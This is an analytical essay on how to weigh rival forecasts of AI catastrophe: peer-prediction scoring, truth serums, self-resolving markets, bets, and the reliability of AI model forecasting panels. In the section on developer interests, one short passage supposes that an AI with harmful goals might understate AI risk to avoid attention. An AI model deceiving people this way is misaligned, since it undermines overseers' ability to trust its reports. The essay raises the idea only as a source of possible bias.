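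The forecast of total deaths under existing policies could be checked against actual deaths. The median across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the United States reported about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The reported total for 2020 was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, within the range they considered plausible. Someone who had predicted exactly 379,000 would almost certainly have won a smaller prize than someone who said 280,000.

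Most of the forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, typically about 15% away from their true belief.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the Bayesian truth serum, a method that can reward a minority opinion. People answer a question and predict what share of the others will give each answer. They score well if their own answer is more common than people predicted.

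Let *x̄ₖ* be the share of people who give answer *k*, and *ȳₖ* the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Someone who chooses answer *k* and predicts shares *y₁*, *y₂* and so on gets a score of

ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + *α* Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*).

The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second penalises poor predictions and is zero if the predicted shares are exactly right. The organiser chooses the weight *α*, which must be positive.

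Suppose a survey asks a large number of experts whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is at least 5%, and 30% of them say yes. Everyone who says yes predicts that 35% will agree, and everyone who says no predicts that 15% will say yes. The geometric means of the predictions are then 19.3% for yes and 78.4% for no. With *α* = 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First term | Prediction penalty | Score |
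|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 19.3% | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| No | 70% | 78.4% | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.19 |

The minority wins because it is larger than people expected. Answering honestly improves a person's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will expect more yes answers than a typical person does, so they should expect yes to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. His proof requires a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs and draw the same conclusions about others when they hold the same opinion.

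A high score suggests that an opinion is honest, but only sometimes that it is correct. Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to find correct answers to factual questions, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that this mistake is common, so they too predict many "yes" answers. As a result, "no" is more common than people predicted, even when most people say "yes".

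So the method can overcome a majority's mistake if the people who know better also know how many others are mistaken. That condition may not hold for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Their answer would therefore be less common than predicted, and the truth serum would give it a low score even if it were correct.

### Surrogate scoring rules

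*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) treats another person's answer as a faulty measurement of the truth. If you know how often such answers are wrong, you can correct for the errors.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance. The Brier score would be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, but the organiser will never find out which. All the organiser has is a peer's answer, which is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. If the peer says the event happens, the surrogate score is

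(0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = −0.043.

If the peer says the event doesn't happen, swapping the 0.09 and the 0.49 gives 0.623. Neither score is a possible Brier score for this forecast, but on average they equal the correct one. If the event happens, the peer says so 80% of the time, so the expected score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the same calculation gives 0.49. The forecaster therefore has the same incentive to be honest as under the ordinary Brier score.

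The organiser still has to find the 20% error rate, which Liu and Chen estimate from how often people agree. Suppose the true answer is yes for 30% of a large set of questions, and everyone is wrong 20% of the time. A randomly chosen person will say yes to 38% of the questions, two people will both say yes to 22%, and three people will all say yes to 15.9%. If each person still said yes 38% of the time but their answers had nothing to do with the truth, two would both say yes to only 14.4% of the questions and three to 5.5%. Only one combination of error rates and share of true yes answers produces 38%, 22% and 15.9%, provided the organiser knows whether the right answer is yes for more or less than half of the questions.

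The method needs many questions and many people, and each person's error rates must be the same across questions. Most importantly, people's errors must be independent given the true answer. If everyone took their answers from the same newspaper and it was wrong on one question in five, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rates as zero.

A forecast for 2050 also breaks the condition about constant error rates. Liu and Chen turn a probability into a yes or no by a random draw, so a 4% forecast becomes a yes 4% of the time. Suppose the peers would say 4% whether or not a catastrophe was coming. They would miss a coming catastrophe 96% of the time and give a false alarm 4% of the time when none was coming. These error rates sum to 100%, so the denominator of the surrogate score is zero and the peers' answers contain no information. An organiser might not notice,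 because the error rates would be estimated mostly from other questions, which people forecast much better.

Tests on questions with known answers give mixed results. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used peer scores to select roughly the top tenth of forecasters in 14 sets of human forecasts. Averaging those people's forecasts was more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's, and it worked about equally well with five peer-scoring methods.

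*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tested whether peer scores could measure how well students grade each other's work, using simulations and real course data. The results were less encouraging. Most methods did no better than simple baselines, and the ones that measured quality best were the easiest to game. Adding a statistical model of how students grade improved some of the methods.

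The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues only needed to pick a group that was better on average, while Burrell and Schoenebeck wanted to score each student fairly from little data. Peer scores may therefore be more useful for deciding whose forecasts to include in a panel than for choosing between two panels that have already reported 6% and 2%.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

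In an ordinary prediction market, traders make money if they move the price towards the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the outcome with the forecast of the last trader, who has seen everyone else's.

Traders arrive one at a time, look at all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with some small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The final few traders get a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. If a trader changes the forecast from *a* to *b* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

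*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

For example, a trader who raises the forecast from 2% to 4% gains 0.022 units of money if the final forecast is 6% and loses 0.006 if it is 2%.

Traders might still try to mislead those who come after them. The formula pays more when everyone ends up nearly certain, so a trader could gain by exaggerating to push the final forecast towards 0% or 100%. The remedy is to put enough traders between each person and the last one that their additional information outweighs any exaggeration.

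Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under certain conditions. Traders must be rational, care only about their expected winnings, know this about one another, and start from the same prior beliefs. Different private information must lead to different probabilities, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones knew. Traders' private information must also be independent given the outcome, and each trader's information must be useful but not close to decisive.

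The market also has equilibria in which traders ignore what they know and all report the same number. It doesn't prevent these, but it makes them unattractive because traders who leave the forecast unchanged earn nothing.

The requirement of shared prior beliefs is a serious obstacle for AI risk. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with the same priors can't knowingly go on disagreeing. The two sides in the 2022 tournament kept disagreeing, so they must have violated at least one of Aumann's assumptions, all of which the market also depends on.

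Very low probabilities cause another difficulty. The guarantee limits how much a trader can gain by lying, but in one version the number of traders needed can change steeply when the forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unimportant because people have little need for a market when they are already sure. For extinction, however, the difference between 0.01% and 1% could decide whether a government spends billions on prevention. Srinivasan and colleagues also say the design still needs testing with real traders.

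### Who predicted the other forecasters best

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted one another's answers to the long-range questions gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than the worst predictors. The table shows how the best and worst fifths of each group estimated the risk of extinction from all causes.

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
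| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

One interpretation is that people who predict others well deserve more trust because they have considered both sides and understand their opponents' arguments. If so, the result favours low estimates and suggests that the superforecasters and experts would disagree less if everyone understood the other side. The best fifths of the two groups differ by less than a factor of three, while the medians of the whole groups, 1% and 6%, differ by a factor of six.

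But people could also have predicted well just by holding typical views. Many people assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and guesses that everyone else does too will be nearly right about the superforecasters, while someone at 32% who makes the same assumption will be badly wrong. Neither has shown any understanding of the other side. If that is what happened, the two best fifths agreed because the scoring selected people with similar views.

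Carelessness could produce the same pattern. A participant who rushes may both predict other people's answers badly and estimate the risk badly, and when the typical estimate is about 1%, large errors can only be upwards. The groups are also small, with at most about 17 people in each fifth.

A better test would ask forecasters to predict the views of opposing groups, so that they couldn't succeed just by being close to the crowd. Karger and colleagues describe work on forecasting China's future that identifies four schools of thought and asks forecasters to predict what each would say. For AI, the organiser could ask forecasters to predict the medians of the concerned and sceptical groups from the 2023 project, which were 20% and 0.12%. These are so far apart that nobody could get both right by giving their own estimate. The test would still measure how well forecasters understand their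 opponents, which doesn't guarantee good judgement about the risk.

### Bets on the end of the world

Two people can bet on human extinction if the one who expects it is paid first, since he couldn't collect afterward. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

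Let *p* be the probability that AI ends the world by then. Yudkowsky has $100 for certain and expects to repay 200(1 − *p*) dollars. He breaks even when 100 = 200(1 − *p*), or *p* = 50%. On this simple calculation, the bet is attractive to him if he thinks *p* is above 50%, and to Caplan if he thinks it is below.

The calculation assumes that a dollar in 2017 is worth the same as a dollar in 2030, although the bet is also a 13-year loan. If someone values money now at a premium of *d* per year, for reasons unrelated to the end of the world, the break-even probability becomes

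*p* = 1 − 100(1 + *d*)¹³ / 200.

With a premium of 2% a year, this is 35%. At about 5.5% it falls to zero, so somebody with high-interest credit card debt should take Yudkowsky's side even if they are certain the world will survive.

Caplan's break-even probability also depends on trust. It would have been 37.5% instead of 50% if he had thought Yudkowsky was only 80% likely to pay. A pessimist also gains only by spending the money before the end comes, which someone with plenty of savings can do without a bet. Someone who needs cash for urgent work on AI safety, however, might accept very poor odds.

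These complications matter even more for the running pair. Ignoring interest, an optimist who believes the experts' 2% should pay $100 now in return for at least $102 after 2050 if the catastrophe hasn't happened. A pessimist who believes the AI panel's 6% should be willing to promise up to $106. Spread over 24 years, the difference is about 0.17 percentage points of interest a year, and a 4% chance that the pessimist fails to pay would cancel it. The catastrophe in the running pair would leave survivors, so the two sides could also make an ordinary bet that pays out afterwards, but the winner would have to find the loser, and money might be worthless by then.

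### When everyone makes the same mistake

The outcome of a bet paid in advance at least depends on whether the world survives. The other methods score forecasters only against what people say, so forecasters who all make the same mistake can still get a perfect score.

The designers have several replies. Karger and colleagues recruit people with strong records, who have less reason to expect one another to be biased. They also suggest using more than two groups, keeping membership anonymous so that friends can't coordinate, and checking people's reasoning for sloppiness. For self-resolving markets, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest the organiser could choose trusted people as the final traders. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues propose scoring people on how well they predict others' judgements of probabilities, explanations and ways to reduce a risk. This would give readers more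 to examine than a single number.

These measures should reduce laziness and cheating, but they do much less about errors that careful people share. The COVID-19 teams in 2020 and both groups in the 2022 tournament, on the speed of AI progress, included careful people with strong records who made shared errors. Adding more groups doesn't help if they all learn from the same evidence. Organisers can look for shared errors by mixing in questions that resolve soon, but this check has the same limits as any short-range record.

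In the running example, peer-based scoring slightly supports the experts' 2%, because the forecasters who best predicted their peers' forecasts in 2022 gave low estimates. But those estimates were for extinction from all causes, and the result may only reflect who was close to the crowd. Scoring the AI panel's 6% against the experts' median would only penalize it for being four percentage points away. A more useful test would have the AI models and the human experts predict each other's forecasts and reasons, including the conditional forecasts for slow and rapid progress. If one side predicted the other much better than the other predicted it, there would be some reason to think it had already taken the other side's arguments into account.

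## Estimates produced by AI models

The AI panel's 6% needs some checks that the experts' 2% does not, because AI models have a short forecasting record and were trained on text that contains many human estimates of the same risk.

### How the panel produces its number

The Forecasting Research Institute says it selects the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the panel, with no more than one from each model family. In September 2026 these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches and reads the results before giving its probabilities. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

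The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two estimates must average 6%. Since neither can be above 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Only Opus 5's estimate was lower than the human experts'. Fable 5.1's estimate was at least three times Opus 5's, although the same company built both models.

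With so few members, one replacement can change the result a lot. If GPT-6 Astra were replaced by a model that gave the same estimate as Opus 5, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%, even if nothing had happened in the world. The rule brings in new models as they overtake old ones, so anyone following the weekly figure needs to check whether the group of models has changed.

The institute says it uses AI forecasters because they can answer questions about many outcomes and dates without tiring, and can repeat the exercise whenever there is news. These are good reasons to run the panel, but they don't show that its answers are accurate. The institute's evidence for accuracy is mainly how well AI models do on questions that resolve soon.

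### Parity on short-range questions

The institute also runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and many of those questions concern one-off events.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites. The test comparing Cassi's overall accuracy with the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large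 in the same direction about 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, since a test can miss a real difference.

Cassi's system, which isn't on the AI panel, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Alexander estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised systems like Cassi's. The panel's models were probably a little below parity in September, though they could also search the web.

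Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone and updated them little. They normally revise their forecasts as news arrives and work in teams, which research has found do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

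The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by testing people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

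de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change in another Metaculus contest, where AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. A year earlier de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his change of mind.

Good Judgment also asked whether the models were forecasting or just copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for questions taken from forecasting sites, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the prices, and none were demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters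 came closest to beating the prices.

The institute ran its own basic models with and without the price. On an index where someone who always says 50% scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools that the best systems have, and those systems probably depend less on the price.

Models have no reliable market price to start from when they estimate the risk of a catastrophe in 2050. The nearest substitutes are published human estimates, which the panel's models can find on the web. A search for forecasts of AI catastrophe could easily turn up the experts' 2%. Readers of a model's answer therefore need to know what it adds to the human estimates the model found, and a good score on ForecastBench doesn't measure that.

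### Longer horizons and sudden breaks

These contests also cover very short periods. Metaculus says its spring 2026 contest scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a few years had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and there is no obvious reason why accuracy over a few months should be more informative for AI models.

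In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested AI models over longer periods using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. Computer players played many games, and the researchers described the state of each game at one turn to a group of language models. The models then forecast a range of possible values for measures such as each empire's treasury, territory and population at later turns.

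At the shortest range, models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index tended to forecast better. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67, where 1 would mean that a more capable model always did better. At the longest range, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse.

The models' forecasts were wrong mainly at the high end. The more capable models detected rapid growth and extrapolated it, so they raised their highest values but left their lowest ones about the same. When a war or a conquest ended the growth, these highest values were far too high.

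Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On 1,339 seasonal measles records from American states, the correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for those 20 weeks ahead. It was also negative for COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crisis and prices during hyperinflation. Opus 4.6's forecasts of late-1980s Brazilian prices followed the trend, even though its output mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

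Rapid growth was part of the reason the more capable models were less accurate. In a simulated epidemic that grew exponentially and then collapsed, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. When the researchers made the growth linear and kept a similar fall, the correlation was 0.61. Telling the models what the numbers represented restored the more capable models' advantage for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

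Scores on yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. On a question about whether cases will exceed some threshold, the Brier score for a wrong answer is at most 1, whether the forecaster expected twice as many cases as occurred or a million times as many. The more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions about Freeciv at the longest range, with a correlation of 0.45. ForecastBench planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026, which should make such errors easier to see.

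The institute chooses its panel using the same capability index, so it may be choosing the models most likely to extend a trend too far. If the models assume that AI's present fast progress will continue until 2050, their 6% is probably too high. But the catastrophe question is a yes-or-no question, the type on which greater capability helped. The models Merrill and colleagues tested were also older, with scores of 114 to 155, while the panel expects the top score to reach 176 by March 2027.

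Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. As an example, Alexander cites a forecast from summer 2026 in which top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A model that underestimates AI progress might also underestimate the danger, so it isn't clear whether a reader should adjust the 6% up or down.

### Asking 241 models

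The panel has only four members, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a similar question to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI researchers had answered the same question, word for word, in the survey by Grace and colleagues, so their answers can be compared directly with the models'. The models could not search the web, and Kauk asked each one five times at every level of reasoning effort it offered.

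| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. The models' answers have also become more alike. Their standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released from that date on. Newer models didn't give higher estimates overall.

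The 10% and the panel's 6% answer different questions, because Kauk asked about existential catastrophe and set no deadline. The relevant point for the running pair is how the models arrived at such similar answers. Kauk thinks they probably didn't judge the risk independently but repeated an average of what people had written. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and such sources may have influenced others without being mentioned. The models' 10% also lies between the researchers' median and mean, roughly where an average of human opinion might fall.

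Kauk found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, which simple repetition of training text doesn't explain so well. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the higher estimates may reflect a better assessment of the danger. They may also reflect differences in training text or methods.

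More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, but it raised the top of the 90% range that each gave. The top was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort, while the bottom barely changed. The top also rose more with the model's price than the bottom did. This resembles what Merrill and colleagues saw in Freeciv, where the more capable models raised only their high values. The higher risk estimates from expensive models could therefore reflect better judgement or the same tendency to extend a trend too far, and Kauk's data can't separate the two.

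Single answers were also noisy. Nearly half of the variation between them came from the same model answering differently when asked again. The panel's models do research before answering, which could make their answers more or less stable, but a small change from week to week in the panel's 6% estimate may just be noise.

### How many opinions four models are worth

AI models that learned from much of the same text can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, who are unlikely to do so. We can calculate how much weaker it is with a standard formula.

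Suppose each of *n* forecasters has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The error of their average then has variance

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

If the forecasters were independent, *ρ* would be zero and the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. Dividing *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* therefore gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate.

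*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation, *ρ*, of 0.77 among three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. At that correlation, four models count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent opinions. Adding more models hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 1.3.

| Correlation between errors | Four models are worth | 241 models are worth |
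|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 opinions | 4.9 opinions |
| 0.5 | 1.6 opinions | 2.0 opinions |
| 0.77 | 1.2 opinions | 1.3 opinions |

But 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' forecasts are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who know nothing might independently pick numbers scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, even though their forecasts are uncorrelated.

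*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes this point more generally. Researchers who say that models agree too much need a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and in some cases the excess almost disappears under a different baseline. For example, many models will get a hard question wrong without having influenced one another.

Questions with several possible wrong answers provide better evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which explains part of this. But the paper also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them,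 and the panel's models are selected for this kind of capability.

Nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts of a catastrophe in 2050, so the right row of the table is unknown, but the choice of row matters a great deal. If a reader thinks one model's answer near 6% should double the odds in favour of the higher estimate, three independent answers near 6% would multiply the odds by eight. With a correlation of 0.77, the three answers count as about 1.2 independent answers and would multiply the odds by about 2.3. Including Opus 5's answer of 1.5%, which supports the experts, would reduce the multiplier further.

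Human experts don't think independently either, since they read one another's work and often know one another. Spiro cites research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's forecasting errors, but that figure may not be comparable with the one for the models. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters on Metaculus also tended to err on the same subjects as the three models did, which suggests that the models inherited human errors from their training text. This evidence is weak because Spiro compared only five subject areas. If the models did inherit human errors, even exact agreement between an AI panel and the experts would add less confidence than it seemed to.

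### Developers' interests and training

OpenAI and Anthropic built all four of the panel's models, and both have an interest in what people believe about the risk. A low estimate could reassure customers and make strict regulation seem less necessary, while a high one could make the technology sound powerful and would support Anthropic's public warnings about AI. Developers also train models to discuss controversial subjects moderately, which could make the models less likely to give estimates as low as 0.1% or as high as 50%.

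So far there is little evidence that a model's developer determines its estimate. On the panel, the largest disagreement for which both models can be identified is between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5, but Anthropic's two models also differ by a factor of at least three. Among the 241 models, those from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American ones, a difference roughly like that between 12% and 10%. These comparisons can't rule out a bias common to all developers, because it would not create differences between their models.

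Training can also unintentionally distort forecasts. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. In simulated epidemics that grew and then collapsed, this training made the long-range error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one. It had no such effect when growth stayed steady.

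The older models that Spiro tested also overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A reader can't simply subtract this bias from 6%, because the result would be negative, and newer models may have improved. But a general tendency to predict that events will happen would make an estimate of catastrophe too high.

A dangerous model could be biased in the other direction. An AI system that had acquired harmful goals and wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to understate the risk from AI. Disagreement between models gives some protection against this, unless they all have the same goals.

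Researchers could test for some of these biases by asking open models the catastrophe question before and after assistant training, as Merrill and colleagues did with epidemics. If the answer moved from 2% to 6%, the training would explain much of the gap. They can't do this for the panel's models unless OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to the versions from before that training.

### Tests of estimates that have no answer yet

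Other fields already use expert estimates of things nobody can observe. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) presents a way to test AI models that take the experts' place. Five copies of a model, each with a different professional role, give separate estimates with reasons. Another copy summarises the answers, and the five then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz check whether the estimates are accurate on similar questions with known answers, whether they respond to evidence, and whether they agree with human panels.

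To check accuracy, they used three published tests of how well AI systems can find or exploit security flaws. They hid one result at a time and asked the copies to estimate it from the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other results.

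This is an impressive result for success rates that vary widely, since an error of five percentage points matters little if the true rate is 50%. But it can't settle the running dispute between estimates of 6% and 2%, because the error is larger than the gap between them.

To test how the models' estimates responded to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the descriptions of the tests. On two of the three tests, the correlation between the estimates and the true results fell from above 0.9 to below zero. Most of the useful information was in the systems' names. The models were evidently using this information, as they should, but knowing which system is strongest is much easier than knowing how a catastrophe might unfold.

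The risk panel has made a limited version of this test. Its models gave a higher estimate for 2030 under an assumption of faster AI progress, as one would expect. But Alexander reports that about a year ago the institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, and it is now testing newer models. A stronger test would give the models different evidence, such as better results from research on controlling AI, and see whether their 6% estimate fell. If it hardly changed, that would suggest the models were repeating a memorised opinion rather than responding to evidence.

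Agreement with human panels is the weakest of the three checks, because the panels may be wrong too. In one study, experts and GPT-5.1 estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware. GPT-5.1's answers differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. In another study, on ransomware, the models agreed well with people on probabilities but less well on open-ended numbers, such as how many attackers there would be.

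The models and the experts disagreed more about the distant future. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 with strong warming, both models estimated about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

The running pair of estimates already allows a check for agreement, and the AI panel's answer is three times the experts'. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the reasons for such a disagreement rather than treating it as disqualifying. In the ransomware study, this showed that the models had misread an ambiguous question. After the researchers reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They also found that changing the model altered the answers more than changing the professional role did, so adding models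 from other developers would probably make the risk panel more diverse than assigning different roles to the same four models.

To test whether models are merely repeating people, Kauk suggests training them without any published estimates of AI risk and then asking the question again. No one has done this for the 241 models, and it would be expensive for the largest ones. If models trained this way still gave about 6%, it would be harder to dismiss the number as a repetition of human surveys, although they would still have been trained on human arguments. If their answers varied widely, the present agreement would be weak evidence. A cheaper test would hide published forecasts from the panel's web searches, but the models would still retain some from training.

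Simulated worlds such as Freeciv can provide rare events with known probabilities, which none of these tests can. Researchers can save a game, play on from the same point hundreds of times, and count how often an empire collapses. The 110 to 160 trials needed to distinguish 6% from 2% would take only computer time in Freeciv, instead of thousands of years. Alexander notes that researchers can also change one thing in a saved game and measure its effect directly. The institute is using this to study conditional and causal forecasts.

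The long-range Freeciv test by Merrill and colleagues covered treasuries, populations and similar quantities. Researchers could get closer to the running dispute by asking AI models and human forecasters for the chance of a rare collapse, choosing cases where the models estimate about 6% and the people about 2%, and replaying them. If collapses happened in 2% of the replays, that would be a reason to suspect that the AI panel overestimates rare disasters. If they happened in 6%, the models would have shown skill at estimating rare collapses, which matters for the real question, but not that they can estimate the danger from AI accurately.

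Until someone runs such a test, readers have reason to treat the AI panel as one or two additional forecasters with an excellent record over a few months. Its 6% estimate is worth taking seriously, but the number of models that produced it is no reason to prefer it to the experts' 2%.

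## Decide what to do when the checks leave both estimates standing

None of the six checks gives a strong reason to discard either the experts' 2% or the AI panel's 6%. A government that has to decide about prevention now can ignore both numbers, combine them, report how little anyone knows, or look for a decision that is right at either number.

### Refusing to use the number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. An inductive estimate counts similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. A deductive estimate follows from a reliable model, but nobody has a reliable model of technological progress and government. That leaves subjective estimates,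 which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers at least a hundred times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly on political grounds. Companies may act on a hunch, but a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for instance, would heavily burden the people who use them, and a number that its author can't explain doesn't justify that burden. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

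Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman mainly argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that those claims are harder to examine in words than in numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much.

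One of Hickman's examples unintentionally supports this point. In it, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Nobody could have found this mistake if the example had described the risk only as "negligible" and an attack only as "worrying".

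Hickman is less convincing about accuracy. Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. Those forecasts were useful, but they concerned an event only weeks away, and they could be scored once the outcome was known.

Even a government that refuses to state a probability acts as if it had one. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, a government that understands this and still rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor face the same problem in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory accident reporting. But for now they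 also cautiously recommend promoting competition through open model releases, while conceding that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense only if they consider such an AI fairly unlikely, or far enough away that policy could change in time.

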